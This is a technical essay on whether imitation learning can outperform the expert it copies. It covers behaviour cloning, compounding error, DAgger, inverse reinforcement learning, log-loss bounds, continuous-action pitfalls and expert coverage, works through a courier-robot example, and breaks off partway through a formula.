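# Can imitation learning outperform the expert? Expert coverage, inverse reinforcement learning and generalisation

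## The question and the ideas it needs

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task from recordings of a person or another program doing it. Cevher (2025), in *Lecture 7* of a university course on reinforcement learning, counts ALVINN, a 1989 system for steering a road vehicle, among the first to do this with a neural network. Imitation learning is attractive because people can often show what they want much more easily than they can write it down as a reward, a score for the machine to maximise. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, where demonstrating a grasp is simple but designing a reward that produces one can be hard.

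*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), treats whether an imitator can outperform its expert as a common point of confusion. It answers that imitators are not in general meant to do so, and that methods that try to outperform the expert add some further mechanism to the copying. This seems roughly right, but it leaves open which mechanisms work, what information they require, and what counts as outperforming the expert.

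### States, policies, returns and demonstrations

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some *state*, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next, and takes an *action*. The environment then gives a *reward*, which is a number, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A run lasts H steps, where H is the *horizon*, and its total reward is its *return*. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Because both the policy and the environment can be random, researchers compare policies by their expected return, J. Some researchers let runs continue forever and discount later rewards by a constant factor per step. This changes the formulas slightly but hardly affects the arguments below.

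Take a delivery robot that has to learn a courier's round from the recorded runs of a human driver. At the depot there are two actions, the main road and a shortcut. The main road has a bend, where the driver either stays on the road or runs off it. A delivery by the main road is worth 6, a run that ends in the ditch is worth 0, and a delivery by the shortcut is worth 10. The driver always takes the main road, completes the delivery in 90% of runs and ends in the ditch in the other 10%. No recorded run uses the shortcut. The ditch is the driver's own doing, a wrong turn of the wheel rather than ice on the road. (If it were ice, no policy that used the main road could get rid of it.)

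*Occupancy* measures how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. With a fixed horizon, it is a table whose entry d(h, s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step h and takes action a. For the driver, taking the main road at the depot has occupancy 1 and taking the shortcut there has occupancy 0. At the bend, staying on the road has occupancy 0.9 and leaving it has occupancy 0.1.

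*Demonstrations* are recorded runs of the expert that list states and actions but not rewards. The *expert* is whoever or whatever produced them, however skilled. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy and need not be optimal, whereas Cevher assumes an expert with the optimal policy, which by definition nobody can outperform.

*Behaviour cloning* is the most direct way to use demonstrations. It applies supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as the label, and picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest likelihood. The method needs no access to the environment and no further help from the expert. If 10 of 100 recorded runs end in the ditch, the best-fitting policy runs off the road at the bend with probability 0.1, because cloning treats the wrong turns as labels like any others. Theorems about cloning usually assume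 that the problem is *realizable*, meaning that the learner's class of policies contains the expert's; otherwise it is *misspecified*. A well-known weakness of cloning is *compounding error*, in which one mistake can lead to states where further mistakes are more likely. *Interactive imitation* tries to reduce this problem by letting the learner act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, still without seeing rewards.

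*Inverse reinforcement learning*, or inverse RL, tries to infer the expert's purpose by looking for a reward under which no other behaviour does better than the expert's. It then usually optimises a policy for that reward, which requires access to the environment or a model of it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how this differs from cloning with a robot crossing a city. Cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, but not what to do at an intersection the expert never visited. Inverse RL might learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and that preference also applies to streets the expert never drove. Many methods assume the reward is a weighted sum of such features. A policy's *feature expectations* are the expected discounted totals of these features under that policy,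 and together with the weights they determine its return. Many rewards explain the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere. The *feasible reward set* contains all the rewards consistent with the demonstrations, under a stated model of how the expert chooses.

### Three questions in one

Discussions of whether imitation can match or beat an expert tend to run together three questions that have different answers.

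Most of the theory is about whether the learner can equal the expert. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) state the goal in its standard form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected return should fall short of the expert's by no more than ε. This condition is one-sided, so a learner that beats the expert also satisfies it. A theorem of this form therefore allows outperformance but gives no reason to expect it.

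The learner outperforms the expert if it achieves a strictly higher expected return under the true reward, which the learner never observes. This is possible only if the expert is suboptimal.

Whether the learner can act well in states that nobody demonstrated is separate from the other two questions. A robot that copies the driver perfectly gets the same return as the driver, but it may drive badly on the shortcut, which it never takes. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) formally states that a policy can take any action in a state with zero occupancy without changing its occupancy. The expert's occupancy therefore gives no information about what to do in states the expert never visits. The learner needs some other assumption, such as that similar states call for similar actions.

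The gap matters once the learner leaves the demonstrated path. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in deployment, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets. Moving to a new environment makes this problem more severe. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to argue for inverse RL, because imitation can work in the expert's environment, but the learner can take a reward to a new environment and optimise it again there.

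A learner can handle new states well without outperforming the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe networks that learn from experts that are slow, specialised algorithms, and then run on problem instances far larger than those algorithms could practically handle. This extends the range of problems that can be solved, but the networks' solutions may be no better on the instances both can solve. Conversely, a robot can outperform the driver without entering any new state, just by no longer driving into the ditch. To outperform the expert by taking an undemonstrated shortcut, however, a learner must act in undemonstrated states.

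### Why an exact copy earns exactly what the expert earns

To get the expected return of a policy, multiply each reward by how often the policy collects it, and add up over all steps, states and actions:

J = Σ d(h, s, a) × r(h, s, a)

For the driver this is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the same identity with costs in place of rewards. The policy enters the sum only through its occupancy, and it enters linearly. Subtracting the expert's return from the learner's therefore gives

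J(learner) − J(expert) = Σ [d(learner) − d(expert)] × r

If the two occupancies are the same, every bracket is zero, and so is the difference, whatever the reward is and however good the expert was. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word "ceiling" for the limit that the quality of the demonstrations sets even on perfect imitation. An exact copy also earns no less than the expert.

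Any gain must therefore come from a departure from the expert's behaviour, but whether a departure helps depends on the reward. If the learner's occupancy differs from the expert's in any way, we can take the difference d(learner) − d(expert) as the reward. The learner's gain is then a sum of squares, which is positive, so it outperforms the expert. If we reverse the sign of this reward, the learner does worse than the expert by the same amount. Restricting rewards to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't change this, because we can bring both rewards into that range by adding a constant and scaling by a positive factor, which preserves the sign of the gain. Choosing a departure that improves on the expert therefore requires information or an assumption about the reward, or about the expert's mistakes.

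Equal occupancy is sufficient for equal return but not necessary, since a learner could match the expert's return by taking a different road also worth 5.4 on average. Viano and colleagues study learners that match the expert's return without matching the states the expert visits. A learner also never has the expert's true occupancy, only a sample of it. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment, a learner that matched the sample exactly would have to avoid every state and action that happened to be missing from the data. In the courier example, ten recorded runs contain no ditch with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35%, and a robot that copies those ten runs earns 6. Other samples of ten contain two or three ditches, and the copy earns less than 5.4. Averaged over all possible samples, the copy earns 5.4.

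Learning from several experts does not by itself let a policy outperform the best of them. If two drivers start from the same depot and contribute equally many runs, a policy that reproduces the pooled occupancy earns the average of their returns. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this for single predictions in *Transcendence*. If an expert picked uniformly at random labels each input and data is unlimited, the best-fitting model is the plain average of the experts. Reward is linear in that average, so at least one expert always does at least as well as the model. To outperform the best expert, the learner has to alter the average instead of reproducing it.

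### What the courier's robot can earn

A robot that copies the driver exactly earns 5.4, while one that stays on the road every time earns 6. The second robot improves on the driver by treating rare actions as mistakes, which is correct here. If the driver had found the shortcut late and used it in only 10% of runs, the same rule would have discarded the best action in the data.

The third robot has the true reward and a map, so it can plan. It finds the shortcut and earns 10, nearly double what the driver earns. The demonstrations contributed nothing, since the robot could have planned the same route without them, but in a harder problem they might save it a lot of search.

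Now suppose the robot has the map but doesn't know the true reward. The shortcut might be worth −5 instead of 10, because it crosses a customer's garden. Both rewards give 6 to every recorded delivery and 0 to every recorded ditch, so no number of recorded main-road runs can distinguish them. The driver's return is 5.4 under both, because the driver never takes the shortcut. For a robot that does take it, the two rewards differ by 15 points. If the robot thinks the shortcut is worth either 10 or −5, it should leave the main road only when it gives the value of 10 a probability above 11/15, about 73%. It cannot work out that probability from the demonstrated values alone.

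A theory of how the driver chooses routes might help distinguish the garden from the reward of 10. If the driver knew about the shortcut and never took it, that is evidence for the garden. Inverse RL that assumes the main road is the driver's best option rules out the reward of 10 altogether. That inference is sound for a well-informed driver but wrong for one who had never heard of the shortcut.

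### Better than whom?

"Outperform" means achieving a higher expected return than the expert under the true reward, but authors use several baselines for the expert. Zhang and colleagues say their model shows "transcendence" if it achieves a higher expected return than the best of the experts who produced the data. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, define two other baselines, the average return of the recorded demonstrations and the return of the best single demonstration. The optimal policy is a further baseline, which a learner can match but not exceed.

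Adding a second driver to the courier company shows how much these can differ. This driver also keeps to the main road but ends in the ditch in 30% of runs, and so earns 4.2 on average. We assume that both drivers contribute equally and that there are enough runs for the averages to be stable.

| Baseline | Its return | Robot that copies both drivers (4.8) | Robot that never leaves the road (6) | Robot that takes the shortcut (10) |
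|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 4.8 | equal | better | better |
| Best expert | 5.4 | worse | better | better |
| Best single demonstration | 6 | worse | equal | better |
| Optimal policy | 10 | worse | worse | equal |

The middle robot beats both drivers, even though it does only what they did on most of their runs. It therefore outperforms the best expert without finding a better way to do the task.

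The best single demonstration is an odd standard when results depend partly on luck. A driver who catches every green light may record a run that no policy can match on average, and the best run is likely to be luckier in a larger dataset. A learner can therefore fall short of this standard without being worse than any expert. The average of the demonstrations is also unreliable when there are few of them. In the 35% of cases where the first driver's ten runs are all clean, their average is 6, so a robot that earns 6 only matches the demonstrations, even though it beats the driver's long-run average.

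Some comparisons in the literature are with rival algorithms rather than with the expert. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, report that a single policy learned from several people's data can outperform even the best of them. They also report beating competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, but this does not show how often the policy beat the people. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list speed and low memory use among the advantages of imitators over algorithmic experts. These are useful, but a policy that makes the same decisions faster has the same return unless the reward depends on time.

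## Copying actions, and what happens outside the demonstrated states

A clone trained on a finite sample sometimes acts differently from the expert. In a task with many steps, how much this hurts performance depends heavily on what the clone does after its first mistake.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a robot has to stay in a lane for 100 steps and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. It learned to steer from recordings of a driver who never left the lane. At step 30 it steers slightly too far to the right and ends up on the verge. The training loss counted only states in the recordings, none of which were on the verge, so training did nothing to make the policy behave sensibly there. The policy still outputs a steering angle, extrapolated from what it learned in the lane. If that angle is also wrong, the robot moves further out, into states even less like the training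 data.

Supervised learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Cloning violates this assumption because the clone's own actions determine its later inputs. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that, as a result, the bound on the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

Say the robot makes a mistake with probability 1% at each step it spends in the lane. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the calculation for the case where it never gets back. The first mistake comes at step t with probability 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1), and the robot then loses that step and all later ones, 101 − t of the 100 steps in total. Summing over t gives an expected loss of about 37 steps. If the robot instead returns to the lane at once, it loses one step per mistake, and the expected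 loss is about 1 step. The robot's error rate on the driver's states is the same in both cases, so testing it on held-out recordings would not reveal which case applies.

At an error rate of 0.1%, the two losses are 4.9 steps and 0.1 steps. Doubling the horizon to 200 doubles the smaller loss but nearly quadruples the larger one, to 18.8 steps.

### The performance difference lemma

An identity called the performance difference lemma splits the gap between two policies into the effects of single decisions. Let Q_expert(h, s, a) be the expected reward from step h onwards if the learner takes action a in state s and the expert then takes over. Let V_expert(h, s) be the same quantity when the expert chooses that action as well. Then

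J(learner) − J(expert) = Σ_h E[ Q_expert(h, s, a) − V_expert(h, s) ]

where the states and actions come from the learner's own runs. In words, we go through the states the learner reaches, ask at each one how much its action gains or loses compared with the expert's choice, assuming the expert does everything afterwards, and add up the answers.

The proof uses a policy that follows the learner for t steps and the expert after that. With t = 0 this policy is the expert, and with t = H it is the learner. Raising t by one changes who makes a single decision, and the H resulting changes in value add up to the difference between the learner's performance and the expert's. For the courier's robot that never leaves the main road, the decision at the depot contributes nothing, because the driver makes the same one. At the bend, staying on the road is worth 6, while the driver's mixture of staying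 and leaving is worth 5.4, so the robot outperforms the driver by 0.6.

The lemma also holds with the two policies swapped:

J(expert) − J(learner) = Σ_h E[ Q_learner(h, s, a) − V_learner(h, s) ]

with states and actions now from the expert's runs. This version suits cloning, because those are the states in the data. Take a deterministic expert, one that always chooses the same action in the same state at a given step, and a learner that disagrees with it with probability ε at each step. Agreement costs nothing. A disagreement at step h costs at most the H − h + 1 units of reward that are left, if each step pays between 0 and 1. The total is at most εH(H + 1)/2.

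That is Ross and Bagnell's order-εH² bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the quadratic growth is tight, since in some problems a policy with error ε does lose that much. The bound can still be loose in a particular case. For H = 100 and ε = 1%, εH² is 100, the entire return, but even the robot that never recovers loses only 37.

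### Asking the expert where the learner goes wrong

The first version of the lemma gives a better bound but needs different data. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε on the states the learner visits, and one wrong action adds at most μ to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total loss is then at most μHε, where μ is called the *recoverability constant*. In the road example, μ is 1 if the driver can steer back from the verge immediately. It is close to 100 if the verge is a cliff, and the bound is then of order εH² again.

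Recoverability is a fact about the expert and the environment. A driver's ability to get off the verge does not help a robot that has never seen it done, so the robot needs labels for the states it gets itself into. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Let the current policy act, and record the states it reaches.
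3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, at least one of the policies has a loss of at most μHε plus a constant. Here ε is the error of the best single policy in the learner's class on all the states collected, so it may not be small if the learner cannot represent the expert. The proof also requires a training method with "no regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight.

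Ross and colleagues tested this on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space, using a human's steering as the demonstration. The cloned policy fell off the track about as often after 20 laps of data as after a few. They attribute this to the human's laps, which were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger, which also collected one lap per round, produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position it had no example of, and more recordings did not help there either.

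DAgger's advantage over ordinary supervised training shrinks when the learner's mistakes have little effect on what it sees next. Ross and colleagues also had a program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as one input among many. The program got 83.6% of letters right with ordinary supervised training and 85.5% with DAgger.

### What unseen states cost

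The bounds so far take the error rate ε as given. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how small ε can be with N recorded runs, for problems with a finite number of states, S. The policies they consider may use a different rule at every step, so seeing what the expert does in a state at step 3 gives no information about what the expert does in that state at step 4.

With a deterministic expert, a clone is right wherever it has an example and may be wrong elsewhere. Its error at each step is therefore at most the probability that the expert is in a state no recorded run visited at that step. A state that the expert visits with probability p is missing from all N runs with probability (1 − p)^N, so it adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error. This term is small for common states, which the data almost surely include, and for very rare ones, which hardly matter. It peaks at roughly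 0.37/N, when p is about 1/N. Summing over S states gives an error of order S/N per step, and the quadratic bound then gives a loss of order SH²/N over H steps. With 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 runs, the expected error is at most 0.07% per step and the expected loss at most about 3.7 steps.

No algorithm can do better than this order in the worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the expert's action leads to a new random state, while any other action leads to a dead end with no reward and no way out. Many of the states have a probability of about 1/N, so the learner regularly reaches one it has never seen. Querying the expert does not help, because a learner in the dead end learns nothing more about the other states. Its most informative strategy is therefore to follow the expert's advice at every step, which produces the same data as ordinary demonstrations.

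The dead end is an extreme case, since drivers can usually correct a mistake. In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues therefore also assumed recoverability. Under this assumption, a learner that can query the expert achieves a loss of order μSH/N, but the limit remains SH²/N for a learner that has only recordings.

Knowing the dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state, helps in another way. A robot with an accurate simulator can work out which action on the verge leads back to the lane, even if nobody has demonstrated it. MIMIC-MD, an algorithm proposed by Rajaraman and colleagues in 2020, splits the recordings in half. It copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half. For the remaining states, it uses the second half to estimate how often the expert goes to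 each state after passing through one of them, and chooses actions that reproduce those frequencies. The loss is of order SH^(3/2)/N, which is 10 times smaller than the quadratic rate when H = 100. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues later proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) that no algorithm can improve on the power 3/2 once there are three or more states.

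| What the learner has | Mistakes may be final | Expert can recover at a cost of at most μ |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| Queries to the expert | SH²/N | μSH/N |
| Recordings and known dynamics | SH^(3/2)/N | no separate result |

The table gives worst-case losses for a deterministic expert, leaving out constants and logarithms.

### Counting whole runs instead of steps

For more than a decade, these results supported the view that cloning has a built-in disadvantage in long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra considerably changed that view in a 2024 paper. They study maximum-likelihood cloning, which is the same as minimising the *log loss*, in the realizable case. They measure error over entire runs and write Π for the learner's class of policies.

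For a deterministic expert and a finite class of deterministic policies, the argument is short. Suppose some policy in the class departs from the expert at least once in a fraction p of the expert's runs. The chance that none of n recorded runs exposes this is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). So the chance that any such policy in the class fits all the data is at most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving gives

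p = log(|Π|/δ) / n

So with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that fits all the recordings agrees with the expert from start to finish in all but a fraction p of runs. If no run can return more than R, the loss is at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a class of a million policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 1%, p is about 1.8%, and on the 100-step road the robot loses at most about 1.8 steps on average, even if the verge is a cliff.

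The older analysis arrives at H² because it starts from an error rate per step. An average error of 1% per step could mean that 1% of runs are wrong throughout, or that every 100-step run contains one mistake, and a bound that uses only the average has to allow for the second possibility. Foster and colleagues bound the fraction of runs with any mistake directly. Their general theorem, which also covers experts that act randomly, uses the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The squared distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole runs falls as log|Π|/n. If the expert acts randomly, the guaranteed loss shrinks more slowly, in general as the square root of log|Π|/n.

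H no longer appears explicitly in the formula, but R and log|Π| can both depend on it. If each step gives a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the loss grows linearly with the horizon. If the only reward is for a completed delivery, the loss need not grow with the horizon at all. The size of the policy class does not depend on H if each policy applies one rule at every step, but if a policy may use a separate rule at each step, log|Π| is proportional to H. With S states and A actions there are A^(SH) such policies, so log|Π| = SH log A, and with R = H the bound becomes SH² log A/n. Apart from the factor log A, this is the limit that Rajaraman and colleagues found in 2020, so the two results are compatible. *On the Value of Interaction*, also by Rajaraman and colleagues, had already shown the effect of using one rule at every step in a special case. When the expert's choices follow a linear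 rule with d parameters, their loss bound falls from order dH²/N to dH/N if the parameters are the same at every step.

Log-loss cloning therefore achieves the linear growth that once seemed to require querying the expert during training. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, interactive methods cannot improve on it, even in benign environments. A gap remains in two cases, when policies change from step to step in a recoverable environment and when the learner's class does not contain the expert. The second case may well explain the results in the two games. The kart's steering was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which is unlikely to reproduce a human's steering, and the expert in Super Mario Bros. was a planner with access to the game's internal state, which the learner never saw.

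### When actions are continuous

The run-counting argument requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly. This is possible when the action is a chess move or the next word of a text, but not when it is a steering angle, where a good clone might be off by a hundredth of a degree at every step. If any difference counts as an error, this clone is always wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give a simple class of functions that a learner can fit to within 1/n from n noiseless examples, while the probability of an exact match stays at zero. In such cases, neither the εH² bound nor the log-loss analysis is informative for deterministic experts.

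The choice of measure does not fully explain the difficulty. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems that seem easy to control. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both under the expert's control and with no control at all. They construct a family of such problems where supervised learning achieves a small error on the expert's states, but every smooth, deterministic clone can still do badly. In the worst case, the clone's loss when it controls the system for H steps is at least of order 1.05^H times that error, up to a ceiling. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

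A one-dimensional example, simplified from theirs, shows the mechanism. Let x be the robot's signed distance from the centre of the lane. Each step multiplies x by 1.1 in one vehicle and by −1.1 in another, then adds the robot's correction. The learner doesn't know which vehicle it is controlling. The expert always drives with x = 0, so the recordings contain no corrections. Close to the centre, any smooth policy corrects by some multiple kx. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.1 + k in one vehicle and by −1.1 + k in the other. Whatever k is, at least one of these has a size of 1.1 or more, so a tiny deviation keeps growing in that vehicle.

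Unlike the stable systems in the theorem, this toy vehicle drifts when left alone. In the stable systems, doing nothing would be safe, but it fails to copy the expert in the demonstrated states. A smooth policy that copies the expert there must also respond in some way in nearby states, and the data don't determine which response is safe. The result applies to any learner that has only the recordings and returns a policy of this simple kind, including inverse RL without access to the environment and methods given the true costs. Simchowitz and colleagues prove growth of order 2^H for every kind of policy when the system is unstable without the expert's control.

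Several common practices in robotics avoid the result for stable systems. One is *action chunking*, where the policy carries out a short sequence of actions without checking the state in between, so the system's stability damps the error. Another is the *diffusion policy*, which samples actions from a distribution that depends on the state. In simulations of the hard stable system, chunking removed the exponential growth. Ordinary cloning performed worse in use as training continued, even though its error on held-out recordings fell. Purely random commands outperformed every learned policy, because the system settles on its own. Knowing the dynamics also helps, because the learner can then consider only policies known to be stable.

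Better data can also be enough to limit compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error of plain cloning grows only polynomially with the horizon if the expert keeps the system stable and the states it visits are sufficiently spread out, for instance because of noise in its actions. A driver who wobbles a little demonstrates corrections that recordings of a perfect driver would not contain.

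### Is a good expert easier to copy?

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* (2010), concluded that near-optimal experts require far fewer demonstrations. In their analysis, the expert's policy may be random, but the learner uses a deterministic classifier whose action differs from the expert's with probability at most ε at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1 over H steps, they bound the loss by 2√ε·H² for any expert, and by 4εH³ + Δ for an expert whose return is Δ below the optimum. To halve the part of the loss that comes from copying errors, the learner must cut its error rate to a quarter under the first bound but only to half under the second.

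Their example makes the idea plausible. In it, an optimal expert picks at random between two equally good actions in every state. A deterministic clone chooses a different action from the expert half the time but is still optimal, because both actions are optimal.

The comparison of the two bounds is weaker evidence. For an optimal expert with H = 100, both bounds are below the maximum possible loss of 100 only when the error rate is below one in 40,000. A lemma in Rajaraman and colleagues' later 2020 paper implies a loss of at most εH² in the same setting for any expert, good or bad. This is because the expert's actions match the classifier's throughout in all but a fraction εH of runs, and the deterministic clone produces each matching run at least as often as the expert does. At an error rate of one in a million, Syed and Schapire's bounds are 20 steps for any expert and 4 for an optimal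 one, while the bound from the lemma is 0.01. So the advantage of a near-optimal expert in Syed and Schapire's theorems came from a loose bound for other experts. The example with two equally good actions still holds, but it shows that the error rate can overstate the harm, which none of these bounds take into account.

Knowing that the expert is optimal can help in the worst case if the learner also knows the dynamics, but with recordings alone the SH²/N limit stands even for an optimal expert. Rajaraman and colleagues show in their 2021 work on the quadratic barrier that, with known dynamics, three states and a reward only at the end, a learner that knows the expert is optimal achieves a loss of order 1/N, whatever the horizon. Without that knowledge, the loss has to grow with the horizon, at least as √H/N. Knowing the expert is optimal rules out every reward under which some other policy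 would have done better, so the learner has fewer possibilities to guard against.

### Closeness limits gains as well as losses

All these guarantees limit only how much worse than the expert the learner can do, so outperformance is possible but not guaranteed. The terms in the performance difference lemma can be positive, as they were for the robot that stayed out of the ditch, but the proofs replace each term with its worst possible value.

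When the theorems guarantee that the learner's runs are close to the expert's, they also limit how far the learner can outperform the expert. If the two distributions over runs differ by at most a fraction p, the returns differ by at most Rp, up or down. The courier's driver earns 5.4 in a task where no run is worth more than 10, so a clone with p = 1.8% earns between 5.22 and 5.58. That limit on p rules out avoiding the ditch altogether, which would mean departing from the driver in 10% of runs, and taking the shortcut every time, which would mean departing in all of them. More recordings of the same driver make p smaller, which reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss.

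## What expert coverage is and what it limits

*Expert coverage* is the extent to which the demonstrations include the states another policy would visit and the actions it would take. Researchers define it in several ways, and a dataset can satisfy one definition but not another.

### Three definitions

*β-coverage* requires the expert to spend at least a fraction β of its time steps in each state, for some β above zero. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) assumes this because a learner with unlimited recordings of the expert then knows what it does in every state. The fractions add up to 1, so in a problem with a million states β is at most one in a million.

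*Support containment* requires every state that one particular target policy would visit, and every action it would take there, to have positive probability in the data, however small.

*Concentrability* measures how thin the data are for the target policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, define it as the largest ratio between the target's occupancy and the data's:

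C = max over s, a of d(target; s, a) / d(data; s, a)

A ratio of 10 means that some action in some state is ten times rarer in the data than in the target's own runs. The courier's driver, who always takes the main road and ends in the ditch in 10% of runs, gives these ratios, calculated separately at each step:

| Target policy | Return | C with the driver's recordings | C if the driver had taken the shortcut in 10% of runs |
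|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the original driver | 5.4 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Always stays on the main road | 6 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Always takes the shortcut | 10 | infinite | 10 |

If every state-action pair has a probability of at least β in the data, no policy has a ratio above 1/β. A finite ratio implies support containment, and the two are equivalent when there are finitely many states and actions. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) uses the term all-policy coverage for when the same finite bound on the ratio holds for every policy, and notes that this is hard to satisfy in a game like Go, where almost any position can be reached by some policy.

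Tang and colleagues' β-coverage counts only states, so it doesn't fit neatly into this ranking. Suppose the courier's van sometimes starts the day halfway along the shortcut. The driver now visits every state but still never turns into the shortcut from the depot, and the shortcut policy's ratio is still infinite. Covering the states is enough to learn what the expert would do, but finding out whether something else would be better requires covering the actions too. (The word "coverage" also turns up for the facts known to simulated experts, for the data behind an inferred reward and for what a pretrained language model can already produce.)

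### Coverage can limit compounding error

Suppose a clone disagrees with the expert at a rate ε on the expert's states, and visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. It then disagrees at a rate of at most Cε on its own states. By the performance difference lemma, its loss is at most μCHε, where μ is again the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) give this bound alongside the usual H²ε in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*. With 100 steps, a 1% error rate, μ = 1 and C = 5, the limit on the loss falls from 100 steps to 5. Once C reaches 100, coverage no longer improves the bound.

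If the learner's class contains the expert and data are unlimited, the learner can recover the expert's policy. Coverage matters when the class does not contain the expert. Spencer and colleagues describe a car that has learned to brake whenever it was braking a moment ago, because this predicts a human driver's next action almost perfectly. If the car brakes once by mistake, it then keeps braking.

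The proposed remedy, ALICE, uses a simulator to estimate how often the current policy reaches each state, then gives more weight in training to recorded states that the policy visits more often than the expert did. With suitable training losses, this removes the factor C from the bound without querying the expert again. But because the weights are ratios of probabilities, the method fails in states that the expert has zero probability of visiting. In those states, a learner with a misspecified policy class has to query the expert.

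Spencer and colleagues speculate that the ratios are often finite in real tasks, in which case reweighting would be enough. They also found that plain cloning does very well on the standard imitation benchmarks, and they attribute this to the learner's policy class containing the expert. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that cloning will work on tasks where coverage is poor.

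### Two problems that demonstrations cannot tell apart

Poor coverage limits every method. Suppose two problems have the same dynamics and rewards wherever the expert goes and differ only elsewhere, and the expert behaves identically in both. The recordings then have the same distribution in both problems, so any method produces the same policy, or the same random mixture of policies, in both. If leaving the demonstrated path increases the reward in one problem and reduces it in the other, no method can get both right.

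The courier's shortcut is such a case, even if the robot sees the rewards of the recorded runs. If the robot takes the shortcut with probability q and otherwise stays on the road, its expected return is 6 + 4q when the shortcut is worth 10 and 6 − 11q when it is worth −5. The worse of the two is highest at q = 0, so the most any method can guarantee is 6, the return of the best policy the data cover. A robot that tries the shortcut in 10% of runs averages either 6.4 or 4.9, and 4.9 is less than the driver earns.

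Without recorded rewards, the robot can't guarantee any improvement on the driver, since the ditch might be the outcome worth having.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when the ratio for the optimal policy is infinite, improvement is impossible without further assumptions. This is slightly too strong. The shortcut's ratio is infinite, so a robot given the recorded rewards can't guarantee the optimum, but it can still improve on the driver's 5.4 by staying on the road.

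Further assumptions help by ruling out one of the two problems. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) compares definitions of coverage that allow for such assumptions. *Robust concentrability* is based on prediction errors instead of visits. It measures how much worse a model that fits the data could be on the target policy's path than on the data. If the robot's model correctly assumes that the van handles the same way on every road, the robot can also learn to steer on the shortcut from recordings of the main road, but it can't learn from them whether the shortcut crosses a customer's garden. A Bayesian version averages over the plausible models instead of using the worst one, and is never larger than the robust version.

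### Precise experts and varied experts

An expert can improve coverage by varying its behaviour, but this can lower its average return. If the shortcut gives a return of −5 and the driver tries it in 10% of runs, the driver's average return falls from 5.4 to 4.36, and an exact clone's return falls by the same amount.

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, argue that the source of the variation matters. They call a dataset good if the policy trained on it stays close to the states the expert visits. Writing D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, they prove that

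D(learner's states, expert's states) ≤ (1/H) Σ_t (H − t) × E[ D(learner's action, expert's action) ]

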